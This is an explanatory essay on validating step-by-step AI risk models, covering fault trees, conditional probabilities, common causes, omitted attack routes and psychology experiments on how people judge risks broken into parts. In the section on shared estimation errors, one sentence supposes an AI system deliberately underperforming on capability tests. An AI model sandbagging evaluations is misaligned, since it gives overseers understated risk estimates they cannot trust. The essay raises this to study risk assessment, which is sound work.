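# Validating step-by-step AI risk models, and the problem of common causes

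## How a step-by-step AI risk model is built

A step-by-step risk model splits a bad outcome into the steps or failures that lead to it, assigns a probability to each, and combines the probabilities into one risk figure. Engineers developed the approach for accidents that happen too rarely to estimate their probability by counting them. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree, the best-known diagram for such models, in 1962 for a study of the Minuteman missile's launch controls. Boeing was using it on civil aircraft by about 1966, and the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 applied it to nuclear power. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) reports that an early calculation for the Apollo moon programme gave such a poor chance of success that NASA turned away from quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986.

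In the past two years, researchers have built such models for artificial intelligence, chiefly to estimate how much damage criminals or hostile states could do with an AI system's help. Researchers usually cannot compare the final figure with outcomes, because the catastrophes have not happened. Defenders of the models therefore point to step checks, meaning any test, data or review that bears on one step's estimate and not on the final figure. The value of these checks depends on how the steps combine, so it helps to build a small model first.

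### A worked example

Analysts draw the steps as one of two kinds of tree. A fault tree starts from the bad outcome and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from an event such as a burst cooling pipe or an attacker's first email and follows successive branches forward to the possible outcomes, including good ones. Wherever several inputs lead to one result, a fault tree joins them with an AND gate if all of them must occur, or an OR gate if any one is enough.

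Suppose a criminal group wants to lock a company's files and demand a ransom. The group must get into the network, spread from the first machine to the file servers, and encrypt the files and backups before anybody notices. All three steps are necessary, so the model joins them with an AND gate. The group can get in by tricking an employee into giving up a password or by breaking in through a server the company forgot to update. Either route is enough, so the model joins them with an OR gate.

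An analyst estimates that the password trick works in 20% of attempts and the server route in 10%. The chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that both fail:

1 − (0.80 × 0.90) = 0.28

Adding 20% and 10% would give 30%, which double-counts the 2% of attempts in which both routes work. The multiplication inside the bracket assumes that failure on one route doesn't change the odds on the other.

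Now suppose that half of the attempts that get in go on to reach the file servers, and that 40% of those that reach the servers end in encryption. The chance of the whole attack is then

0.28 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.056

or about one attempt in eighteen. An event tree gives the same answer along with the other endings: 72% of attempts never get in, 14% get in and go no further, and 8.4% reach the servers but fail to encrypt.

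The words "of those that" make the 40% a conditional probability, which is the probability of a step given that stated earlier steps have happened. If every number in the chain is conditional in this way, multiplying them gives an exact result, however closely the steps depend on one another. The result can be wrong if the analyst cannot get the conditional number and uses a similar one instead. For example, hired testers in a trial might start at the file servers of typical companies and manage to encrypt the files 40% of the time. Real attackers, however, reach the servers of companies that failed to stop them spreading, and such companies are probably also worse at watching their backups.

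### From one attempt to a year of harm

Regulators and developers want a figure for a year, in money or lives. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, get there by surrounding the chain with three more factors:

annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

With 40 criminal groups, five attempts each and $2 million lost per success, the ransom example yields 11.2 successful attacks and $22.4 million of damage a year. This is the baseline, the risk without AI help. If an AI system then writes better emails and saves the groups time, so that the password trick works 30% of the time and each group makes eight attempts, an attempt succeeds 7.4% of the time and the annual damage rises to $47.4 million. The difference of $25 million is the uplift. Separating the number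 of attempts from their success rate lets a modeller see that the extra attempts contribute more to the uplift than the better emails do. The extra attempts alone would have raised the damage to $35.8 million, and the better emails alone to $29.6 million.

Real models use ranges instead of the single numbers in the example. Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. They turn the answers into probability distributions and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for every factor and calculates the total. The spread of the totals reflects the experts' uncertainty about the inputs, but not uncertainty about whether the tree itself is right.

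### Why modellers split risks up

The main argument for estimating annual damage step by step, rather than asking a panel for the total, is that more data exist for the steps. There is no record of AI-enabled catastrophes to count, but many of the steps have incident reports and historical case studies, and AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) mostly measure narrow skills that correspond to single steps. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) states that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output.

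Splitting a risk into steps also helps analysts work through disagreements. Two analysts whose totals differ tenfold may find that they disagree about only one step, and can then look for evidence on it. Splitting also lets them compare defences. In the ransom example, training that halves the success rate of the password trick cuts the chance of a successful attack from 5.6% to 3.8%. Better-guarded backups that halve the success rate of encryption cut it to 2.8%. If the two defences cost about the same and a company can afford only one, the backups are the better choice.

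A final number can also be compared with a limit. The US aviation regulator requires that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, and Murray and colleagues want AI risk to be open to the same sort of test. They add that a numerical forecast can fail. If a model predicts ten times the damage and the yearly loss figures do not change, somebody has to find the mistake, whereas a forecast of "significantly more damage" is much harder to refute.

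They acknowledge that splitting the model into finer steps has drawbacks. An expert who judges whether a state's hackers will get into a network draws on everything she knows about break-ins, including routes she could not list. If she instead judges each listed route separately, her estimates leave out that tacit knowledge. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for neighbouring steps, in which case the combined number does not describe any attack that could happen.

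### Who asks for such models

The most explicit demand comes from the European Union, whose AI Act puts special duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A code of practice sets out how to meet those duties. Signatories commit to analysing every systemic risk they identify, which includes modelling the risk (Measure 3.3) and estimating it (Measure 3.4), according to the *Code of Practice Explorer*, an unofficial online edition from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The code is voluntary, and signing it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) states that providers may satisfy the Act by other means and that the European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026.

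Signatories to the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) accept that their risk modelling will often need to be at least "state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. The code does not define the state of the art in risk modelling, and Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus on what it is. They find the same gap in California's SB 53, which has developers assess catastrophic risks (roughly, events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage), and in the safety commitments that 16 AI developers signed at the 2024 Seoul summit. All three documents call for risk assessment but leave the method largely open.

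Developers already do the first half of the work. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, advises companies in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) to write out the chain of steps an attacker must complete, state their assumptions about the attacker's skill and tools, and look for the bottleneck steps where AI help would matter most. But companies mostly use capability thresholds to decide whether a model is too dangerous. The Forum accepts that risk thresholds would measure the danger more directly, though it considers future risk too complex and uncertain to estimate reliably.

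There is also no agreed standard for validating these models. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show an AI risk model is valid without outcomes, which the model is meant to prevent. Their workshop proposed some partial substitutes. Analysts can test how much the result changes when an input changes, or they can do a step check, which compares a single component with a controlled trial, such as one that measures how much better novice hackers do with an AI system than without it.

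### Does the method fit AI at all?

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) think that probabilistic risk assessment, as engineers call this family of methods, needs substantial changes to work for AI. To assess a power grid, an engineer diagrams the generators, transformers and breakers, finds a failure rate for each, and combines the rates. A neural network can't be divided into components like these. Its behaviour also changes with further training and new releases, and a capable system may fail in ways that nobody has included in a diagram. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

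Their remedy gives up some precision for broader coverage. Assessors estimate likelihood and severity in wide bands, each perhaps a factor of ten. They look for hazards by working through an organised list of the system's aspects: its capabilities, its specialised knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. They then trace causal paths forward from the system and backward from the harm, write down their assumptions, and collect the results in a report card. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming, which seems fair.

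The objection about components is weaker against a model of a cyber attack than against a model of an AI system going wrong by itself, because the steps in an attack chain are an attacker's actions on a target's network, which security specialists have long experience describing. The worry about paths missing from the diagram applies to both kinds of model.

### Three ways for the figure to be wrong

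Someone who doubts the 5.6% in the ransom example can check separately whether each step estimate is right, whether the analyst combined the steps correctly, and whether the list of routes is complete.

A step check tests only whether the estimate for a step is right. If a security firm sends ten thousand fake emails and the password trick works on 20% of the targets, the 20% estimate is well supported. But the test doesn't show whether companies that fall for the emails also neglect their servers, or whether there is a third way in. Murray and colleagues ran a small check of this kind on their own procedure. Before a cybersecurity expert reviewed twelve probabilities, they falsified three of them, along with the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. With one reviewer and three planted errors, this is modest evidence, and it concerns the probabilities in the tree, not the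 tree's structure.

Jackson and colleagues report that most current models treat their inputs as independent when combining them, and that modellers can rarely justify this. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. Checking every pair of inputs for such links quickly becomes laborious because five inputs make ten pairs and ten inputs make forty-five. Murray and colleagues partly address this by making each step's probability conditional on success at the earlier steps. They still treat alternative routes as independent, and they do not measure the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although they expect easier attacks to draw more attackers.

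Leaving a possible route out of the model always lowers the estimated chance of a successful attack. If the group could also get in through a supplier's maintenance account, and this worked 15% of the time, the chance would rise from 5.6% to 7.8%. Modellers can allow for missing routes with a "leak" term, a small extra probability for causes they have not drawn. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity. They also had to choose a few scenarios from some 560 combinations of attacker, target and method, and they concede that their choice favours kinds of attack that have happened before. They argue that new kinds will probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. Participants in the workshop were more concerned that many present models may give only lower bounds on the risk. Such estimates are good enough for ranking defences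 but are a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

### Common causes and shared errors

Several steps can also go wrong together, in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is a common cause, a condition in the world that makes several steps or safeguards more likely to succeed or fail together. Suppose that half of all companies have a well-staffed security team. Intruders reach the file servers at the poorly staffed companies 80% of the time and, once there, encrypt the files 70% of the time. The figures for the well-staffed companies are 20% and 10%. The averages are 50% and 40%, the same numbers as before, and a trial at randomly chosen companies would confirm both. Multiplying these correct averages gives 20%. But intruders complete both steps 56% of the time at poorly staffed companies and 2% of the time at well-staffed ones, which averages 29%, so the attack as a whole succeeds 8.1%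 of the time, not 5.6%.

A shared estimation error is a mistake in the analysis, whether in data, method or judgement, that pushes several estimates in the same direction. Suppose an analyst rates an AI system's help at every step using tests that understate its ability, either because the testers failed to draw it out or because the system deliberately underperformed. If the true probability of each of the three steps is a quarter higher than the estimate, the chance of the whole attack is 10.9%, nearly double the estimated chance. Murray and colleagues expect this problem to outweigh every other input once somebody represents it explicitly. They call it a common cause of underestimation, but it needs a different fix from the staffing problem. An analyst who knows about the staffing can add it to the tree and estimate the steps separately for each kind of company. Redrawing the tree doesn't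 correct estimates that all come from the same weak tests. That requires evidence from another source, such as a second team that elicits the system's abilities by other means.

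## What accurate step estimates imply about the whole chain

Suppose an analyst has checked every step in a chain, and every estimate turned out right. Whether the final figure is right too depends on which probability the checks measured. The favourable case follows from the chain rule of probability:

P(all steps succeed) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

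The probability of passing every step is the product of each step's probability given the steps before it. If 400 of 1,000 attempts pass the first step, 100 of those pass the next and 25 of those pass the last, then 400/1,000 × 100/400 × 25/100 = 25/1,000, because each denominator cancels the numerator before it. This holds regardless of why the attempts that passed one step went on to pass another. The analyst can also take the steps in a different order, as long as each probability is conditional on all the steps already counted.

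Accurate conditional estimates for every step guarantee an accurate total, at least for the routes in the model and the kind of attempts that the checks covered. The analyst doesn't need separate evidence about common causes, because the conditional estimates already include their effect.

But getting these numbers takes many attempts. To measure the last step properly, a tester needs attempts that have already passed all the earlier ones. If each of five steps stops half of the attempts, the tester must start with 1,600 to have 100 left for the fifth. By then the tester has almost run a whole-chain test, which runs the full sequence and records whether each attempt reaches the end, and could simply count the successes. Step checks are attractive because they avoid this work. Testers start in the middle of the chain, on typical targets, and measure how often the step succeeds on them.

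### When the checks give only average rates

A step's unconditional rate is how often it succeeds across all targets, regardless of what happens at the other steps. Suppose large trials have confirmed that five necessary steps each have an unconditional rate of 0.5. If the steps are independent, the chain succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 0.031. But the same five rates are compatible with any probability from 0 to 0.5. The probability is 0.5 if all five steps succeed on the same half of the targets and fail on the other half. It is 0 if the second step fails on every target where the first succeeds. Trials of the separate steps would give the same results in both cases.

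These limits are the Fréchet bounds. George Boole worked on such limits in 1854 and Maurice Fréchet found them for every possible form of dependence in 1935, according to Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories. For an AND gate with n inputs they are

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

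The upper limit holds because a chain cannot succeed more often than its hardest step. The chain reaches the lower limit when failures at different steps fall on the same attempt as rarely as possible. Each limit is possible under some pattern of dependence, so an analyst can't narrow the range without evidence about how the steps are related.

How much the independence assumption matters depends on the step probabilities. If five steps each succeed 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds between 75% and 95% of the time, so the product, 0.77, is off by at most 0.18. The possible error is proportionally much larger for three safeguards that each fail once in a hundred uses. Multiplying their failure rates gives one joint failure in a million uses, but checking each safeguard separately shows only that all three fail together at most once in a hundred. The factor of 10,000 between those figures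 comes from assuming independence. Step checks therefore give weak support for claims that a risk is very low, because those claims depend most on independence, which the checks do not test.

Ferson and colleagues call the belief that analysts may ignore dependence one of the field's "pernicious myths", and they add that even analysts who know better sometimes ignore it for lack of data. Partial knowledge of the dependence can narrow the range for the whole chain. An analyst who is confident that success at earlier steps never makes a later step less likely can raise the lower limit from zero to the product of the step probabilities. For the five steps at 0.5, the range is then 0.031 to 0.5, so the upper limit is still sixteen times the lower.

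### Weak targets and strong targets

Nobody expects the same half of all targets to fail at every single step, but a much milder common cause can still make the product badly wrong. Suppose that half of the targets are weak, and each of the five steps succeeds against them with probability 0.9. The other half are strong, and each step succeeds with probability 0.1. Within each group the steps are independent. The average for every step is again 0.5, but the whole chain succeeds with probability

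0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 0.295

This is over nine times the product of the averages. Following 100,000 attempts through the chain shows where the difference comes from.

| Step | Success rate on random targets | Success rate on attempts still in progress | Attempts left | Attempts left if steps were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 41,000 | 25,000 |
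| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 36,500 | 12,500 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 32,810 | 6,250 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 29,525 | 3,125 |

The first step filters out most of the strong targets. Nine-tenths of the remaining targets are weak, so the second step succeeds 82% of the time instead of 50%. By the third step, almost no strong targets remain.

Larger trials of the separate steps would only confirm the 0.50 more precisely, so they would not reveal the problem. Twenty runs of the whole chain would probably reveal it, because multiplying the averages gives an expected total of fewer than one success, while the true average is about six.

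The error also grows with the length of the chain. With two steps the true figure is 1.6 times the product, and with ten it is nearly 180 times. An analyst who splits the steps more finely and measures an unconditional rate for each can therefore get a less accurate result, even though every new estimate is correct.

### The same dependence at an OR gate

At an OR gate, the mix of weak and strong targets has the opposite effect. Suppose the five steps are instead five alternative routes into a network, each with an average success rate of 0.5. If the routes were independent, at least one would work 97% of the time. With half the targets weak and half strong, at least one works only 70% of the time. The routes mostly succeed against the same targets, so a group that has failed on four of them is probably facing a strong target and is likely to fail on the fifth too.

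An analyst can therefore know that a common cause exists without knowing whether it raises or lowers the overall probability. Suppose an attacker has two routes in and then needs two more steps, each with an average success rate of 0.5. Assuming independence gives a 0.19 chance that the whole attack succeeds. The mix of targets lowers the chance of getting in from 0.75 to 0.59 but raises the chance of the whole attack to 0.40. If the attacker instead has five separate routes to the goal, each with two steps, assuming independence gives 0.76, and the mix of targets lowers it to 0.52. The independent estimate tends to be too low when an attack requires a long chain of steps and too high when there are many alternative routes.

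In a fault tree for data loss, a company's three backup systems feed an AND gate. Any one working backup keeps the data safe, but the tree's inputs are failures, and all three must occur for the data to be lost. A condition that disables all three backups makes the loss more likely. Ferson and colleagues list fire, flooding, vibration and contamination among such causes in engineering. They point out that if one cause can trigger every failure on a path to the bad outcome, the risk of that outcome can essentially equal the risk of the cause. Nuclear engineers use the beta factor to estimate the share of failures that come from such causes.

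### Conditioning on the previous step only

It is hard for an expert to estimate the probability of the ninth step given the first eight. One shortcut is to condition each step only on the one just before it. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use this shortcut in nine models of cyber attack, reasoning that an attack fails if any of its steps fails.

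The shortcut is exact if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones. If nobody can reach the file servers without first getting into the network, then "reached the servers" already includes "got in". It is also exact if the earlier steps add no information about the current step once the analyst knows how the previous one went. Every step can be necessary for the attack without either condition holding. Step three may succeed even if step one fails, though the attack as a whole would then fail.

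An example with two fair coins shows how the shortcut can go wrong. Step one succeeds if the first coin lands heads, step two if the second coin lands heads, and step three if the coins match. Each step has a probability of one half, and knowing the result of the previous step doesn't change it. The shortcut gives ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8. But if both coins land heads, they always match, so all three steps succeed with probability 1/4. If step three instead requires the coins to differ, the shortcut still gives 1/8, but the true probability is zero.

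Any two of the three steps in this example are independent. An analyst who tested every pair for a link would find none, but could still be wrong about the probability of the whole chain by a factor of two. Testing every pair is already laborious in a model with ten inputs.

For the weak and strong targets, the shortcut is more accurate than multiplying averages. Suppose a tester tries all five steps on every target, whether or not the earlier ones worked. Each step after the first then succeeds on 82% of the targets where the previous step succeeded, so the shortcut gives 0.5 × 0.82⁴, or 0.226. The true figure is 0.295, and multiplying averages gives 0.031. The shortcut is still too low because it uses only the previous step's result, and two successes are stronger evidence of a weak target than one. The gap widens as the chain gets longer, and with ten steps the shortcut gives less than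 half of the true figure.

### How errors in the estimates add up

So far we have assumed that every step estimate is exactly right. Real estimates are a little off, and multiplication can turn small errors into a large one. If an analyst overestimates each of ten steps by a factor of 1.3, the product is too high by a factor of 1.3¹⁰, or about 14.

Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If each of the ten estimates is equally likely to be 1.3 times too high or 1.3 times too low, and the errors are independent, the typical error in the product is a factor of about 2.3. The chance that all ten errors go in the same direction is 1 in 512. Splitting a problem into ten parts therefore makes the result fairly robust to random errors, but not to a consistent bias in one direction.

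Checks on individual steps may be too weak to detect such a habit. Suppose the true rate at each of the ten steps is 0.50 and the analyst has estimated 0.65. A trial of twenty attempts at one step would typically produce ten successes where the analyst expected thirteen. Even if 0.65 were right, about one trial in eight would produce ten or fewer, so the analyst would have no strong reason to change the estimate. The same could happen at all ten steps, and every estimate would pass its check while their product was 14 times too high.

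Pooling the ten checks would expose the error. They would show about 100 successes in 200 attempts, against the 130 expected, and chance almost never produces a gap that large. Reporting only that each step "passed" discards this evidence. But pooling works only if the trials are free of the fault that affected the estimates. If the same poor tests produced both, the trials will match the estimates and both will be wrong.

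### One uncertain number used twice

A subtler problem arises when an analyst is unsure of a probability and uses it in more than one place. Suppose two identical valves must both fail for an accident to happen. The analyst thinks the failure probability for this type of valve is either 0.01 or 0.19, with equal odds, so the mean is 0.10. Because both valves have the same failure probability, whichever it is, the chance that both fail is the average of 0.01² and 0.19², or 1.8%. Squaring the mean gives only 1%.

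In general, the mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance:

E[X²] = (E[X])² + Var(X)

The more uncertain the rate, the larger the shortfall from multiplying the means. George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan described this mistake in "Pitfalls in risk calculations" (1981), and nuclear engineers call the effect state-of-knowledge correlation. Song and Kim explain in *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation* (2023) that it arises because reliable parts seldom fail. Analysts don't have enough data on any one valve, so they pool the records of similar valves and give them all the same uncertain rate.

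Song and Kim give the size of the effect for a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve that analysts often use for failure rates. For n components that share a rate, the true mean of the product exceeds the product of the means by a factor of

exp(½ n(n − 1) σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the rate's logarithm. Engineers usually state the uncertainty as an error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, which equals exp(1.645σ). With an error factor of 10, two components give a ratio of about 7. With three components it jumps to about 360, though this depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A gamma distribution with the same mean and variance gives about 94.

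The same arithmetic applies if all targets are alike but the analyst can't tell whether each of the five steps succeeds with probability 0.9 or 0.1. The expected chance of success is again 0.295. With a mixture of weak and strong targets, that means about 30% of attacks will succeed, but here either about 59% will succeed or almost none will. A handful of whole-chain tests would show which.

A modeller can easily fix this in a computer simulation by drawing the uncertain rate once per run and using that value everywhere the rate applies. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), from the US electricity industry's research institute, includes guidance on handling the effect when calculating a plant's mean risk. A model of AI misuse needs the same care if one guess about an AI system's coding ability is used for both the step of writing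 malicious software and that of hiding it.

### Routes and defences missing from the model

Checking the estimate for each step cannot correct for anything the model leaves out. Adding an omitted scenario, the supplier's maintenance account, to the ransom model raised the chance of a successful attack from 5.6% to 7.8%. Adding an omitted defence would lower it. Suppose many companies pay for an outside monitoring service that the analyst forgot, and it stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Adding only this service would lower the chance from 5.6% to 2.8%, while adding both the account and the service would give 3.9%.

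An analyst who has overlooked both cannot tell from the checks whether 5.6% is too high or too low. Sending ten thousand fake emails would give a precise success rate for the password trick but no information about maintenance accounts or monitoring services. In principle, an unlisted route could raise the total as high as 100%, and an unlisted defence could lower it to zero. A leak term allows for unlisted routes, but someone still has to choose its size.

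Records of complete attacks are more useful here. If an investigator takes fifty past break-ins at random and finds that all of them followed routes in the tree, she can be 95% confident that unlisted routes account for less than about 6% of break-ins of that kind. She learns much less about routes that attackers have only just begun to use. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, calls this problem completeness uncertainty and deals with it partly through bounding analyses. These address possible sources of risk that the model leaves out, but only those an analyst has thought of.

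### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

One way to allow for mistakes that nobody has found is to give them a probability of their own. A report's figure, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, is only the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the probability that matters is

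P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the upright bar means "given". Suppose a report puts the catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader allows one chance in a thousand that it contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The flaw then contributes one in a million by itself, and the total is a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far likelier explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

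The chance that a paper's argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one and ten biomedical papers in a thousand if papers in every journal received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and a paper can be flawed without deserving retraction. Long arguments are more likely to contain an error. An analysis of whether a particle collider at Brookhaven could create a dangerous form of matter concluded, in around thirty steps, that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had one chance in ten thousand of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

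Some errors come from incomplete models. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy. But a flawed safety argument doesn't mean the danger is real. Five years after the Brookhaven collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that its safety case had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. After correcting for this, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

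Unknown errors could make the true risk lower just as easily as higher, and Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities. But when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher, so their correction matters mostly for tiny estimates. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw would change the 5.6% in the ransom example by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For a new kind of model with untested assumptions about dependence, however, one in a thousand is hard to believe. If the chance of a serious flaw were one in five, and attacks succeeded 30% of the time in that case, the total would be 10.5%, and more than half of it would come from the flawed case. Both inputs are guesses, and Ord and colleagues admit that the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument is the hardest part of the formula to estimate.

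The formula is more useful for identifying claims that no calculation can support. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Checking the steps of the calculation could not justify that number as the actual probability, because the chance of a mistake in the physics is far larger.

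A better way to lower the total is to add an argument that does not depend on the first. A safety analysis that Mangano helped write does this. It argues that black holes from the collider would evaporate immediately, that any that didn't would probably keep their electric charge, and that if they did neither, cosmic rays would already have made enough of them to destroy dense stars that astronomers can still see. A mistake about evaporation would not undermine the argument about the stars. But this method also relies on independence. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million if their flaws are independent, but as high as one in a thousand if they share the same mistake.

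## Experiments on how people judge a risk broken into parts

The calculations so far started from a tree whose branches and probabilities were given. For a new kind of risk, people have to choose the branches and assign a probability to each. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments on how the choice of branches affects the probabilities people assign, mostly using everyday problems and games of chance.

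### The car that won't start

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein drew a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full version had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch was labelled "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and divided them among the seven branches.

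Other participants received a pruned tree, with three of the six named branches missing. All participants were warned in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities. People who noticed the gap should have moved everything the first group had assigned to the missing branches into "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results, and the last column of this table is derived from them.

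| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if people had fully adjusted | "Other" in fact | Share of the missing probability that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

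People assigned the rest of the missing probability to the branches they could still see. In the first student group, the probability assigned to the battery rose from 26% to 43%.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. That seems a little harsh, because on the same pruned tree the mechanics put two and a half times as much of the missing probability in the right place as the students did, though they still misplaced more than half of it. The groups were also small, and only 13 mechanics saw the full tree.

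The experiment compared each pruned group's answers with those of people who saw the full tree, not with garage records. It therefore shows that judgements depend on which tree people see, but not which tree leads to more accurate judgements. A second study in the same series comes closer to the problem of omitted scenarios. People who saw a pruned tree judged starting failures of all kinds to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did.

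These results suggest that the leak term modellers can add to cover missing routes will be too small. If a tree omits routes worth ten percentage points of risk, and the analyst adjusts for them about as well as the people in the table did, the leak term would be between 1.6 and 4.1 points.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate causes left off a fault tree. People may judge how likely a cause is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call availability, and unlisted causes don't come to mind. They may be unsure which problems belong under which heading. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have listed everything important. Availability was the main reason, and unclear headings added to the effect. A warning that the list is incomplete therefore does little good unless someone also thinks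 of the missing causes. The participants in 1978 had already received such a warning.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a later experiment on pruned trees, which have some of their branches removed. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they too failed to adjust completely for what was missing. The same probably applies to a cyber specialist reviewing an attack tree. She will notice some of the missing branches, but her approval is weak evidence that the tree is complete.

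### More detail, higher probability

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two separate branches. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory around effects of this kind in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

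P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Spelling out what a description covers ("unpacking" it) usually increases its support, even though the event itself stays the same. If A has a support of 3 and B of 7, people will give A a probability of 30%. If a more detailed description of A raises its support to 5, the probability rises to 42%. If B is described in more detail instead and its support rises to 11, A's probability falls to 21%.

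In one experiment, students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. Students who judged natural causes as a whole put them at 58%. Those who judged the parts gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. For unnatural causes, the estimate was 32% as a whole and 53% in parts. The true shares at the time were about 92% natural and 8% unnatural. Judging the parts raised both estimates, which made the one for natural causes more accurate and the one for unnatural causes, already too high, less accurate.

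The students may have taken the longer description as a hint that the event was likely. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. A telephone number gives no hint about family size, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

The same experts will tend to give a higher total risk if an analyst lists twelve ways into a network than if the analyst lists four and a catch-all, and a lower total if the analyst lists twelve ways for the attack to fail. These differences can arise without a mistake in any single step.

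### Three spinners

Support theory is about alternatives, the inputs to an OR gate. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, studied the AND gate. He showed people three spinners, each a circle with a black sector, and asked for the chance that all three arrows would stop in the black. The right answer is the product of the three sectors. Most participants were students or others connected with the University of Oregon. For sets of three identical spinners, their average answers were:

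| Chance of black on each spinner | True chance of black on all three | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| 0.125 | 0.002 | 0.08 |

The estimates are too high by factors of about 3, 8 and 40. Three arrows can't all stop in the black more often than the least likely one does alone. Only 22% of participants kept their estimates within this limit on all twelve sets, even though Fischhoff allowed for small errors in reading the sectors. Participants who mostly kept within it still estimated a chance of 0.002 as about 0.02.

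Changing the presentation made little difference. Some participants read that the spinners stood for a landfill leaking, a person coming into contact with the chemicals, and that person falling ill. Others were given an overall chance and coloured in blank spinners to produce it. When the target was 4.2%, they coloured about an eighth of each circle, which gives a true chance of 0.2%.

The same people judged single spinners quite accurately, though they somewhat overestimated the smallest sectors. Multiplying these answers would therefore have given far better results than asking for the overall probability. This is the clearest experimental support for splitting the estimate of a rare event that needs several steps.

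The spinners are also an unusually easy case. They are independent of one another, their chances are visible, and there are exactly three of them, so the experiment contains no common causes and no omitted routes. It can show that people multiply probabilities badly in their heads, a problem they can fix with a calculator. It does not test whether they can judge the chance that the fourth step of a cyber attack succeeds, given success at the first three.

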